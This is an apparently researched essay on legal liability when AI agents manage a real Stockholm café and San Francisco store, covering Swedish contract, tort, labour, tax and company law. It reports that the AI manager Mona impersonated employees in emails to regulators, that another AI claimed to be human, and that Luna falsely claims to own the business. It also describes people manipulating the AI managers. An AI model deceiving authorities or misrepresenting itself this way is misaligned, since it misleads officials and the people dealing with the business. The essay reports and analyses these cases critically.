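# Legal accountability when an AI agent runs a physical small business

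## The parties to an AI-run shop and the kinds of liability

An AI-run shop is a small business in which software does the manager's job and humans do the physical work. The software, called an AI manager, is an AI agent, a program that uses a large language model to plan tasks and carries them out through email, phone, a payment card and other tools. Since April 2026 the research company Andon Labs has run two such businesses, a store in San Francisco with an AI manager named Luna and a café in Stockholm with one named Mona. Both employ people and buy and sell goods, so the ordinary law of contracts, food, work and tax applies to them. Lawmakers wrote most of that law assuming that a human would be in charge.

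A single day at the café might include a bread order, an afternoon shift to cover, a sandwich sale at lunch and a tax return falling due. The AI manager has to order bread before the bakery's deadline. Brooks (2026), in *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe*, reported for the Associated Press on 11 May that it sometimes ordered far too much and on other days missed the deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. The AI manager contacts staff through the chat service Slack, often outside working hours. By November the café logged fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

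Any of these can go wrong. The bakery may want payment for bread that nobody needed, a barista may work illegal hours, or the tax return may contain a false figure. Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, asked Brooks who is to blame if a customer gets food poisoning from a sandwich. Swedish law is fairly clear about who is liable for the bread, the hours and the sandwich. For the tax return, it is clear about who is liable for the money but much less clear about who is criminally liable.

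### The chain of parties

The model provider, the party furthest removed from the shop, develops the underlying AI model. This is Google for the café and Anthropic for the San Francisco store. The next party is the agent builder, which turns the model into an AI manager by adding tools, memory and instructions. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe the wider market for AI agents in the same way, with model providers supplying agent providers, who supply users.

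The user here is the operating company, the legal person that owns the shop, holds its registrations and employs its staff. A legal person is a human or an organisation that can hold rights, owe duties, and sue or be sued. The company's directors are human and have some duties of their own. The other parties are the staff, the suppliers (bakery, wholesalers, landlord, electricity company), the customers, and the authorities that grant permits, inspect kitchens and workplaces, and collect tax. The authorities can become involved early. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that within two weeks Mona had impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

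In these shops, one company has several roles. Andon Labs built both AI managers. It also signed the café's lease, according to PYMNTS, and formally employs the San Francisco staff, according to Fortune (2026). A commercial café owner would more likely license an AI manager from a builder, which would pay to use another company's model. If a customer got sick from a sandwich, the three companies, each with its own insurer, could dispute who was liable. The experiments have not led to such a dispute so far, and they are a poor guide to how one would be resolved.

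The AI manager is not a legal person in Sweden or California, though scholars dispute whether it should be. It therefore cannot own the money on its payment card or owe the bakery anything, and no court can fine it. Fortune notes, as one of the protections for the workers, that their employer is Andon Labs and not the AI, but the AI could not legally have employed them. Every duty in an AI-run shop falls on a human or organisation, or on nobody. Lawyers call it attribution when they treat an act by a human or a machine as the act of a particular legal person.

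### The kinds of liability

Contractual liability is the simplest kind. Whoever makes a binding promise owes what it promised, and a buyer owes the price of goods whether or not anyone was careless. According to the company's own account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. If that order bound the operating company, the company must pay for the eggs, even though the purchase was foolish.

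People who have no contract with the company, or whose loss goes beyond the contract, usually have to show fault. Sweden's Supreme Court (Högsta domstolen) restated the rule in *Dom T 5428-23*, where the network company Skanova claimed more than SEK 9.8 million from the electricity company Ellevio after a fire. Compensation for property damage requires intent or carelessness, unless a statute or a general principle of tort law provides otherwise. In the café, the company might be at fault if it lets the AI manager write the allergen labels and no one at the company ever checks them.

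Strict liability removes that requirement. The injured person has to prove the injury, the defect and the causal link between them, and the other side is liable even if it was careful. Product liability is the main example, and it covers the sandwich. *En ny produktansvarslag* (Regeringen, 2026), the Swedish government's draft of a new Product Liability Act, defines a product as any movable thing or piece of software, and a safety defect as being less safe than one can reasonably expect. The café made the sandwich, so it is the manufacturer. A poisoned customer would not need to find out whether the defect came from a mistake by Mona or a barista, or from a faulty refrigerator.

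Vicarious liability makes one person, usually an employer, pay for a wrong that another committed. Under chapter 3, section 1 of the Swedish Tort Liability Act, as worded in *Lag om ändring i skadeståndslagen (1972:207)* (Svensk författningssamling, 2019), an employer must compensate personal injury and property damage that an employee causes through fault or neglect at work. The employer must compensate purely financial loss only if the employee committed a crime. If a barista carelessly scalds a customer, the company pays. The barista almost never does. *Konkursförvaltaren och principalansvaret* (Schultz, 2014), a study of employer's liability, describes the employee as in principle immune, since the Act requires "extraordinary reasons" before an employee pays anything.

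The kinds of liability described so far compensate the person who suffered the loss, whereas an administrative sanction fee goes to the state. Section 26 of the Swedish Working Hours Act imposes such a fee for unlawful working time. The fee is one per cent of the price base amount (an index figure that the government sets every year) for each worker and each forbidden hour, and it is due even if the breach was neither intentional nor careless. Food businesses face sanction fees too, and for one group of breaches Livsmedelsverket, the Swedish Food Agency, gives a range of SEK 2,500 to 40,000.

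The corporate fine, *företagsbot*, is heavier. Swedish lawmakers have repeatedly rejected criminal liability for companies, and the fine is formally a "special legal effect" of a crime that someone committed in the course of the business. Åklagarmyndigheten's *Företagsbot* (2024), the Prosecution Authority's guidance for its prosecutors, gives a range of SEK 5,000 to 10 million. Åklagarmyndigheten's *Grovt bokföringsbrott*, a 2026 filing in an accounting case, uses the same range. A court can multiply the amount by up to fifty for serious crimes in larger companies, but a single café falls far below the size threshold. Prosecutors bring about 700 claims for corporate fines a year, three quarters of them from the unit that handles environmental and workplace cases. The guidance also mentions food offences and fraud.

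The last kind is personal criminal liability, which a company cannot take on for its people. Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i skattebrottslagen (1971:69)* (2026) provides up to two years in prison for anyone who intentionally gives an authority false information, or fails to file a return, and so puts tax revenue at risk. The gross form of the offence carries six months to six years.

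### Duties of a role and duties that need a human mind

One distinction among these kinds of liability, which mattered little when every manager was human, is whether the duty attaches to a role. Whoever is the employer, seller, taxpayer or food business operator (the EU's term for the person responsible for meeting food law in a business) owes the duties of that role, however it organises the work. A typical example is Chapter 3 Section 3a of the Swedish Work Environment Act, which requires an employer to notify the authority without delay of a death or severe injury at work. A company that replaces its human manager with software is still the employer and still has this duty. Andon Labs told Fortune that Swedish labour inspectors examined the café and that it passed.

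Legislators can also define a legal role by who has control. For ships, *Arbetsmiljölagen*, the Work Environment Authority's edition of the same Act, extends the employer's duties to the shipowner, even when someone else employs the crew. It also extends them to anyone who exercises decisive influence over the ship's operation in the owner's place. A comparable rule for shops could cover an agent builder that in effect runs its client's business.

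Other rules apply only if a person intended the harm or was careless about it, so an AI manager can leave a gap in liability. Suppose Mona sends the staff an instruction that gets a customer hurt, and the barista who follows it has no reason to doubt it. The employer's vicarious liability requires a careless employee, but the barista was not careless and Mona is not an employee. The Tort Liability Act extends the category of employee only to a few other groups of people, including pupils who do real work as part of their training.

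An employer is also liable for its own carelessness in choosing, instructing or supervising those who do its work, which narrows this gap. Schultz cites a 1979 Supreme Court case in which an employer had to pay because he gave an excavation job to an inexperienced and unqualified man without considering its difficulty. The same reasoning could easily extend to a company that entrusts food safety to unsuitable software, though no Swedish court has yet applied it that way. American law has close equivalents in negligent selection and negligent supervision, which Gabison and Xian apply directly to AI agents.

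What the company knew would count heavily in such a case. An Andon Labs employee told Brooks that Mona loses track of earlier orders once they drop out of its context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at one time. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker in August after losing track of the attendance policy it had written. Because Andon Labs has seen its AI managers forget things in two shops, it would struggle to argue that another such lapse was unforeseeable.

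Criminal law is harder to apply to an AI-run shop. A corporate fine requires full proof of every element of an offence, including intent or carelessness, although the prosecutor need not identify the offender. It also requires one of three statutory grounds for blaming the company: a person in a leading position committed the offence, a person with special responsibility for supervision committed it, or the company failed to do what could reasonably be demanded to prevent it. According to the guidance, the person with special responsibility is typically a foreman or shift supervisor, and the company is liable for that person's offences however good its routines were. In an AI-run café, software does the supervisor's job, so the company may have removed one of the people whose offences could most easily make it liable.

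Prevention therefore matters more. A company must be well organised, give relevant instructions, mean them seriously and check that people follow them. Under the guidance, instructions as general as "laws and rules must be followed" are not enough. Mona's opening brief, as Brooks describes it, was to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the operational details by itself and ask for new tools if it needed them. If that was all, it would not satisfy a prosecutor. But poor organisation makes the company answerable only if somebody has committed an offence. If the offence is one of carelessness, a human who neglected to check may well have committed it. If it requires intent, as the tax offence above does, the prosecutor must show that a human knew. For example, if no human knew of the emails in which Mona posed as two employees, nobody had the intent that a deliberate deception requires.

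Authorities and prosecutors can seek some fees without identifying a blameworthy human, but these fees are mostly modest. Corporate fines and prison sentences both require identifying one.

### Which law applies

Three layers of rules affect the Stockholm café: EU regulations, EU directives and Swedish statutes. EU regulations, such as the general food law of 2002 and the AI Act, apply directly as law in every member state. An EU directive requires each state to achieve a stated result, and the national parliament then passes the statute that people sue under. Swedish statutes implement the directives, set the penalties for breaches of many EU rules, and apply alone where the EU has not legislated, as with most of the law on fault and employers.

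The second layer is changing, as product liability shows. Europaparlamentet och rådet's *Direktiv om skadeståndsansvar för produkter med säkerhetsbrister* (2024), the EU's new product liability directive, extends strict liability to software. The Netherlands has passed its own act, which takes effect on 9 December 2026, according to Netherlands Enterprise Agency's *More parties liable for defective products*. The Swedish draft, dated 13 August 2026, would take effect the same day and keep the 1992 Act for products already on the market by then. Under the draft, a sandwich sold on 8 December would fall under the old Act, and one made and sold on 10 December would fall under the new one.

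California is the comparison because Luna's store is there and because no single American law covers these questions. Gabison and Xian point out that the rules on injuries and on acting for others differ from state to state. Federal law also applies to matters such as income tax.

| Area | Whom the law addresses first | Must a human have been at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | The operating company, as the party to the contract | No, for the price of what it ordered |
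| Consumers | The operating company, as seller | No, for the repair or refund of faulty goods |
| Food | The operating company, as food business operator | No for sanction fees; yes for a corporate fine |
| Labour | The operating company, as employer | No for working-time fees; yes for a corporate fine |
| Tax | The operating company for the tax; the responsible human for a tax offence | No for the tax; yes for the offence |
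| Injury | The maker of the defective product: the café for its sandwich, the developer for its software | No under product liability; otherwise usually yes |

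## What AI managers did in real shops

Several kinds of liability depend on whether a human knew of a problem or was careless about it, so it matters which decisions in an AI-run shop humans made. The evidence comes from four experiments involving Andon Labs, two with vending machines and two with leased premises.

### The vending machines

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let an AI manager called Claudius run a small vending machine in Anthropic's office. Claudius ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had web search, a tool for keeping notes and a way to exchange messages. *Project Vend* (Willison, 27 June 2025) quotes its instructions, which told Claudius that it owned the machine, should make a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. They also said that the storage space held about 30 of each product and warned against ordering much more.

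Anthropic's AI manager, Claudius, lost money in its first phase. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). A second phase used a newer model, added inventory tools, customer records and payment links, and ran in San Francisco, New York and London. Revenue improved and weeks with a loss became rare. Because the model and the tools changed together, the results don't show which of them helped. Anthropic still found Claudius worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and imposters.

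A few months before the San Francisco store opened, the two companies put a similar machine in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal. The AI manager again ordered the stock, set the prices and had to make a profit. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that people quickly manipulated it. Saporiti, in *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence*, calls this the failure of the "socialist" vending machine. Journalists with a story to write are unusually difficult customers, so the trial tested the AI's resistance to pressure more than its handling of ordinary trade.

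### The store in San Francisco

Andon Market opened on 10 April 2026. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, had signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and given Luna, the store's AI manager, a debit card. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, Petersson said Luna got a spending limit and the goal of making a profit, but no other direction on what kind of store to open. Luna chose to sell books, candles, prints, games and branded merchandise, and hired two full-time workers.

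Luna has written instructions to work proactively around the clock and make its own decisions, according to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*. Luna and several subordinate AI agents have access to the bank account, email, bookkeeping, security cameras and the internet. Customers talk to Luna through a telephone handset in the store, and employees mostly use Slack to reach it.

In April Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. They were right. On 13 September Schäfer reported that just under $62,000 of the original $100,000 remained. The store had sold 800 products for around $25,000 in about four months, so its monthly sales were lower than its rent. Luna's use of Anthropic's models had cost about $26,000, or some $6,500 a month, which would cover much of a human manager's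 salary.

Andon Labs must have paid some of the store's costs from funds other than the $100,000. The starting money plus revenue, minus what was left, comes to about $63,000 of spending. Four months' rent and the AI costs would make up $56,000 of that, and the remaining $7,000 could not have paid for the stock, the fittings, a mural and two full-time salaries. The store's real loss was therefore probably well above the $38,000 missing from Luna's budget.

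### The café in Stockholm

Andon Café opened on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today (2026). Andon Labs signed the lease and gave the premises to Mona, an AI agent that ran on Google's Gemini at the time. Mona set up the electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and hired a handful of baristas. The baristas can communicate with Mona on Slack or speak to it through a handset on the wall.

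The café's sales were about SEK 44,000 in the first two weeks, or roughly SEK 3,100 a day. By 11 May it had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left from a budget of just over $21,000, according to the Associated Press story in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Landymore (2026) blames the losses on needless supplies. The Associated Press attributes much of the spending to one-time setup costs. That explanation is more plausible because napkins and rubber gloves are cheap.

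The café was almost out of money by June. A screen on the wall showed SEK 18,486, down from SEK 300,000 (about $28,000) on 15 March, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). The starting sum is higher than the Associated Press's figure, perhaps because it dates from a month before the opening. Andon Labs had meanwhile replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT 5.5, apparently to compare how the two models ran the business.

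The café was still unprofitable in November. Tuutti reports that on many days Mona's tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, cost at least as much as the café took in. The June balance could hardly have kept it open at a loss for another five months, so Andon Labs presumably added money. A supplier to an ordinary café in that position would have had good reason to worry about being paid.

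### Who decided what

The AI managers made most of the daily decisions in both shops, while humans did the physical work and took the steps that required a legal person. The table combines details from The Next Web, Nextgov/FCW, Schäfer, Slashdot and Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

| Task | The AI manager | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Luna chose the store's brand, design and opening hours | Andon Labs signed the leases and helped Luna with permits |
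| Stock | Both chose and ordered it | Staff unpacked it and filled the shelves |
| Prices | Luna set them, and wanted no price tags | The store's staff put up price tags anyway |
| Sales | Luna took orders over the store's telephone | Baristas made and served the coffee |
| Staffing | Both advertised jobs, held interviews and assigned work | Andon Labs employs the store's staff and reviewed the one dismissal |
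| Equipment | Luna reported faults | Someone from Andon Labs looked after the café's cash register and technology |

In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written 13 days after the shop opened, Luna claimed to make dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. That week it had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals to sell local art on consignment, and changes to the staff schedule. It asked what it calls the Board for help when a tool broke, when it lacked a capability or when it was unsure about strategy. Luna told Sherwood News that the Board consists of advisers at Andon Labs, who are not necessarily the company's board of directors.

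When someone on the forum Hacker News asked for logs separating human decisions from AI decisions, Luna answered with examples, but a model's account of its own conduct is weak evidence. In August, The Next Web wrote nearly the opposite, that every decision of consequence so far had followed a human prompt. Both accounts could be true if humans prompted the major decisions and left routine purchases to Luna. The August dismissal fits that pattern, since Andon Labs raised the matter, reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried it out. In a dispute over a dismissal, it should therefore be easy to find a human who knew the facts, but there may be no such person in a dispute over a routine purchase, such as a crate of tinned seafood.

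The staff sometimes corrected their manager. At the café, the barista Kajetan Grzelczak asked for a proper fridge for the sandwiches. Mona checked the price and bought a cheaper cold plate instead. But it agreed to stop having sandwiches made in advance after he pointed out that they spoiled before anyone bought them. The staff in San Francisco went further and ignored an instruction about price tags.

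At other times the shop's staff had no power to act. In June John Torous and Jill Noorily, two doctors who work on digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess medical centre, tried to buy something at Andon Market while Luna was offline. The employee was not authorised to accept cash, a card or an app payment. The doctors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks to complete the purchase, The Next Web reports. A human manager would normally have authorised someone to take payments while they were away.

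Andon Market's website advertises the shop as San Francisco's first "AI-owned" store, and Luna writes there that it owns the business. This cannot be legally true, because Luna cannot own anything. Anyone who took the claim literally would be mistaken about who they were dealing with.

### Why the orders went wrong

The best-known mistake is Mona's order of 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas said they could not cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. To avoid fresh tomatoes spoiling, it also ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas started a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see Mona's stranger purchases, including 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and nine litres of coconut milk. Willison quotes these details from Andon Labs' account of May 2026. In San Francisco,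 Luna ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale.

Some of these errors come from the limited context window. A language model keeps no record of its own from earlier sessions, so the agent builder's software has to put the relevant history, such as past emails and orders, in the window each time the model runs. Last week's napkin order may no longer fit, and nothing in the remaining text shows that it is missing. If the staff mention napkins, the model may order them again.

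Saving the records elsewhere solves only part of the problem. Luna's attendance policy was still in its stored memory, but nothing prompted it to look until Andon Labs told it to search, and it then found the policy. An AI manager therefore needs a routine that brings up the right record when it is needed, such as a required check of the stock list before every order.

The egg order had more to do with the AI manager's knowledge of the premises than with its memory. An AI manager knows only what someone has told it about a kitchen or what it can see through a camera, and it may fail to connect those facts with an order. Mona booked a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday without considering that the driver had no key, no door code and nowhere to leave the boxes. A human manager who unlocked the door every morning would probably have thought of that.

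Timing is also a problem, as with the missed bread deadlines. When Nextgov/FCW visited in June, most of the menu was unavailable and Mona had not ordered any cinnamon buns.

By then the café was using GPT 5.5. Grzelczak had noticed that Mona had started checking supplies down to the box and asking whether anyone had tried to sell cinnamon buns to a table. But it had also booked an event for 150 people and forgotten to tell the staff. One visit and one barista's impressions are limited evidence, but they suggest that changing the model did not fix the forgetfulness. The memory and tools that the agent builder supplies may be partly to blame, which would matter if an operating company wanted to recover its losses from someone else.

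Simple measures could prevent many of these mistakes. The instructions for Project Vend already included a rough limit on quantities, and a similar limit at the café would have caught the order for 6,000 napkins. The second phase of Project Vend added inventory tools. A calendar reminder might have saved some of the bread orders. A court deciding whether an operating company was careless could compare the company's precautions with measures like these.

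### How much the experiments can prove

Andon Labs built the AI managers, runs both shops and supplies much of the information about them. It gains publicity whether the shops succeed or fail. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco store beyond marketing the company. That seems too harsh, given how much unflattering detail Andon Labs publishes. Schäfer notes that the company's website shows the store's finances, the models it uses and their instructions. Outsiders have also run into similar problems, including the two doctors who could not pay and the reporter who could not get a cinnamon bun.

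The anecdotes are a poor guide to how often things go wrong. If Luna made dozens of decisions a day, it made thousands in its first four months, and the published blunders are a tiny share of those. They are also the funniest, not necessarily the costliest. But humans at Andon Labs stood ready to stop illegal or unethical decisions, so the record may understate how often an unsupervised AI manager would act illegally or unethically. There was also no comparable shop with a human manager. New cafés often lose money, so Mona's losses alone do not show that a human with the same budget and location would have done better.

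Curiosity about the AI also distorts the sales figures. According to Luna's April post, some customers came for that reason. Business Today claims that most visitors to the café did not know about Mona, while The Atlanta Journal-Constitution describes many patrons who found it amusing. At ordinary café prices, sales of SEK 3,100 a day in April probably meant dozens of purchases, compared with fewer than ten on most days in November. Fading novelty would explain much of that decline, though the half-empty menu must also have hurt sales.

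The workers had more protection than the experiment required. Fortune reports that Andon Labs guarantees the San Francisco employees' pay and has said that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. An owner trying to save money might not offer such protection, so the lack of serious harm to staff so far is little evidence of how workers would fare elsewhere.

The small number of shops hardly matters for some legal questions, such as who has to pay for a particular order of eggs. It matters more for carelessness, because a court would want to know how often AI managers fail and what a sensible owner should have expected. Four experiments are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but they do put later owners, not only Andon Labs, on notice that such lapses happen.

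### Suppliers and officials who never agreed to take part

The founders say they want to see what happens when an AI manages humans, in a controlled setting, before the practice becomes widespread. Backlund told ABC News that they wanted to understand how models behave in situations that will become common, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026). In discussing the café, Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs mentioned the ethical questions that arise when an AI employs people. Lukas Petersson wrote in *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm* that the company also wanted to "add European bureaucracy" to the test.

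The programmer Simon Willison objected on 5 May 2026 that such experiments take time from people who have not opted in. The police received an application for outdoor seating with a sketch by Mona, which had never seen the street, and sent it back for revision. Suppliers often got several emails headed "EMERGENCY" when Mona wanted to change or cancel a mistaken order. Willison compared this with a 2025 experiment called AI Village, which angered the programmer Rob Pike by sending him unsolicited emails of thanks. Willison thought the café's behaviour was much worse because it made work for suppliers and police.

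Involving suppliers without their consent is partly defensible, because they deal with disorganised human customers all the time without being asked first, and they earn money from the orders. But a human who sends a third panicked email in a morning usually feels some embarrassment, while an AI manager can send a hundred with almost no effort. The police, unlike suppliers, don't earn money from being involved. Laboratory tests could answer some of Andon Labs' questions without involving any of these people, though a simulated supplier would not show how a real one reacts.

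Willison wanted human operators to stay involved in every outgoing action that affects other people. A strict version of this rule would cover every bread order and leave little of the experiment, which aims to find out what an AI manager does by itself. A human check on only applications to authorities and changes to existing orders would interfere with the experiment far less. It would have caught both the sketch and the emergency emails while letting Mona continue to order bread.

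## The company, its directors and the signatures only people can give

Andon Labs describes its mission as building "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", according to The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*. Swedish company law does not fully allow this. Software may manage a café day to day, but the company that owns the café must have humans on its board, and they remain responsible for what the software does. If the last director resigns and is not replaced, the company faces compulsory liquidation.

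### Who has to be on the board

A Swedish shop not run by a sole trader is usually a limited company (*aktiebolag*), which is legally separate from its owners, as Business Sweden's *Starting a Private Limited Liability Company* (2026) explains. The Companies Act of 2005 governs limited companies. Its latest amendment, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i aktiebolagslagen (2005:551)* (2026), took effect on 5 December 2026 and does not change the chapters on management, liquidation or damages.

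Directors must be natural persons, meaning humans. *Val av styrelseledamöter*, the law firm Fondia's guide to choosing a board, lists who may not serve: another company, a minor, anyone in personal bankruptcy or under a trading ban, and anyone whose affairs a court-appointed administrator handles. The list doesn't mention software, but an AI manager can't serve either, because it is not a person of any kind.

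At least half the directors must live in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, unless Bolagsverket, the Swedish Companies Registration Office, grants an exemption. A private company needs only one director and a deputy. An American who wanted to run a Stockholm café from California through an AI manager would therefore need an exemption or an EEA resident on the board.

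The Act also forbids appointing a friend who signs the papers and leaves everything else to the software. Nobody may become a director without intending to take part in the board's work, unless there is an acceptable reason. The rule targets front men, whom Swedes call *målvakter* (goalkeepers). The government's draft bill, *Likvidation av aktiebolag*, proposed criminal penalties for breaking this rule. It also proposed that a board may not transfer its responsibility for the company's organisation and management to anyone else.

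Chapter 8, section 4 of the Act lets a board delegate tasks, but not its responsibility, if it acts with care and keeps checking that the arrangement still works. A director may let an AI manager order bread but has to check how the ordering is going. A director who reads the accounts every month and sometimes overrules the AI manager is presumably taking part in the board's work, while one who never opens the accounts presumably is not. Swedish courts have not yet decided how much attention is enough when a board delegates tasks to software.

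The board signs for the company and may authorise others to sign. A managing director, if there is one, may sign in day-to-day business. These signatories must also be human. Under the wording in Svensk författningssamling (2024), Bolagsverket removes directors, managing directors and special signatories from its register if they go bankrupt, receive a trading ban or come under an administrator.

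Companies must also report their beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control them, typically through more than a quarter of the votes. If a company has so many small owners that nobody qualifies, it can register that it has no beneficial owner, but it cannot register its AI manager instead.

Sources differ on which company runs the Stockholm café. The Northern Voices reports that the café's website names Vectorview AB as the operating company and gives an email address for Mona. Most other accounts name "Andon Labs", which PYMNTS describes as both the tenant and the employer. Both could be right if "Andon Labs" is a trade name for more than one company, but a baker with an unpaid invoice has to sue the correct one. The website is reasonable evidence of which company sells the coffee, but it doesn't show who sits on the board or which company signed the lease and the employment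 contracts. For that, the baker would need the contract itself and Bolagsverket's register, where each company has a ten-digit number.

### When the company's debts become the directors' debts

The owners and directors of a limited company normally don't have to pay its debts. But directors must compensate the company for harm they cause intentionally or carelessly in the job. They sometimes have to compensate outsiders too, if they broke the Companies Act or the accounting rules. Separate rules can make them liable for the company's unpaid tax. A supplier who relies on the rules on lost capital doesn't have to prove that a director caused the loss, which makes those rules harsher than the ones on ordinary damages.

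*Försiktighetsregeln som ett framtida kapitalskydd i aktiebolag*, an article on how Swedish law protects creditors, gives SEK 25,000 as the minimum share capital for a private company. A hypothetical café company starts with that minimum and a SEK 275,000 loan from its parent company. On 1 January it has SEK 300,000 in the bank and equity (assets minus debts) of SEK 25,000. It then loses SEK 50,000 a month.

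The board must act as soon as it has reason to believe that equity is below half the registered share capital, here SEK 12,500. The café reaches that point after about eight days, with about SEK 287,500 still in the bank, so an AI manager that monitored only the bank balance would miss it. If the parent had instead given the SEK 275,000 with no right to repayment, equity would have started at SEK 300,000 and the café would not have reached the limit until late June.

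When the company reaches this limit, the board must immediately draw up a *kontrollbalansräkning*, a special balance sheet that calculates equity by the Act's own rules. If the company has an auditor, the auditor reviews it. The board may count assets at what they would sell for. This could help a company that owns a good espresso machine, but it is unlikely to help one that holds goods with little resale value, such as 6,000 napkins.

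If the balance sheet confirms the loss, the shareholders must meet and decide whether to wind up the company. If they choose to continue, they have eight months, as Sveriges Domstolar's *T 4448-17*, a Supreme Court judgment from 2018, sets out. Within that time, another meeting must consider a new balance sheet, and equity must be back at the full share capital of SEK 25,000, not just half of it. Otherwise, the board has two weeks to ask the district court to liquidate the company. In the example, equity at the end of January is minus SEK 25,000, so the parent would need to contribute SEK 50,000 to restore the share capital, and another SEK 50,000 for each further month of losses.

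Suppose the board does none of this, and the special balance sheet was due by 1 March. From then on, the directors are liable, together with the company, for every new debt it takes on. The café runs out of money at the end of June but keeps ordering, and by the end of August it owes SEK 90,000 for bread, rent and electricity from those two months. Creditors can demand the full SEK 90,000 from any one director, though they can collect it only once. The company alone is liable for an unpaid SEK 20,000 invoice from February and for the parent's loan.

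A director can escape liability by proving they were not careless, for instance by showing that they formally objected when the board decided not to draw up the balance sheet. Shareholders also risk liability if the company carries on after the second balance sheet has obliged it to liquidate, according to *Information kontrollbalansräkning*, a guide to the procedure from the municipality of Dorotea.

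The real café may have come close to the limit. By June it had SEK 18,486 left. If all its starting money was equity, all its spending was loss and the share capital was SEK 25,000, it was less than SEK 6,000 above the limit, and one unpaid delivery could have taken it below. Those are large assumptions. Equipment keeps some value, and the test applies to the whole company, which may have business and money besides the café's.

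An AI manager makes these rules more dangerous for directors because it can take on debts quickly and without anyone noticing. PYMNTS reports that Mona once placed ten orders with the same supplier in 48 hours. During a period of personal liability, each order would have been a new debt for the directors. As I read the duty to keep checking a delegation, directors who knew that the AI manager lost track of its orders would struggle to defend themselves by saying it had told them the finances were fine.

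The article on creditor protection argues instead that the limit does too little. A company's debts are often many times its share capital, so it tends to go bankrupt before the rule requires the board to act. The loan in the example made the company reach the limit early, but a baker mostly wants to know whether the café can pay next month's invoice, and the SEK 12,500 limit is a poor guide to that.

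People who are not on the board can also be liable. In Högsta domstolen's *Dom T 8723-23* (2025), the owners of several shopping centres claimed about SEK 20 million from two men behind CashCom, a company that sold gift cards. One was only a deputy director, but the court held him liable as if he had been a full director because CashCom could not act without his agreement. To be liable in this way, a person must actually decide, alone or with others, what the company does. Owning shares or having the power to sign is not enough. The court said that such liability should be exceptional.

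One judge, Dag Mattsson, dissented. He argued that the statute names only directors, and that a rule this severe has to be clear about whom it covers. That is a fair point, since nobody registers as a de facto director and people may not know they are one. But it is hard to rebut the majority's answer that, without the extension, whoever really runs a company could avoid the risk by putting someone else on the board.

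The AI manager may well make the actual decisions in an AI-run café, but the court was writing about natural persons. Its reasoning fits a human who sets the AI manager's goals, controls its budget and overrules it when necessary while the formal director stays passive. An agent builder's employee who did all that for a client's café would have reason to worry.

### What BankID proves

Swedish authorities and companies mostly check identity online through BankID, which banks issue to individuals with a Swedish personal identity number. Nearly all Swedish adults use it, according to Fortune's *Why going cashless has turned Sweden from one of the safest countries* (2024). The user approves a login or signature on a phone or computer, typically with a code. The service then receives the user's name and identity number, with cryptographic proof that the approval was made with that person's BankID.

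A BankID signature is strong evidence of whose BankID was used and weaker evidence of what the person meant to do. Fortune describes how Ellen Bagley, a 20-year-old from Linköping, followed a link to confirm a sale on a second-hand clothing app. The link opened BankID, and thieves robbed her. BankID also doesn't prove that someone may act for a company, so the service relying on it has to check that separately, against Bolagsverket's register or a power of attorney.

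An AI manager has no personal identity number and cannot get a BankID. A director could give it a phone and a code, but BankID is personal, and the director would have trouble denying responsibility for whatever the AI then signed.

Mona could identify what needed to be done, but some steps required a human. When Andon Labs sent it the lease, it produced a prioritized task list that included the food registration, the landlord's approvals and a $13,000 deposit, PYMNTS reports. It then obtained the permits for food and outdoor seating, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. But humans signed the lease, and it also takes a human with an electronic ID to register a company's directors online or log in to the Tax Agency to file the company's returns.

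The police's online service for outdoor seating did not require BankID, so Mona could apply by itself. Whether an AI manager can apply without a human therefore depends on how each authority has built its form, not on how much trouble a false application could cause.

Under EU law, a company can have its own electronic seal, which shows that a document comes from that legal person and that nobody has changed it since. Software can apply the seal automatically. The EU's digital identity wallet may make such identification more common. Cavling (2026), in *Glöm din gamla plånka*, reports that the wallet will bring driving licences, ID cards and digital signatures into one system from 2027. The EU rules provide for wallets for legal persons as well as humans. An AI manager could then show which company it works for without using a person's identity, although a human with authority would still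 have to give it access.

### The street sketch and the borrowed names

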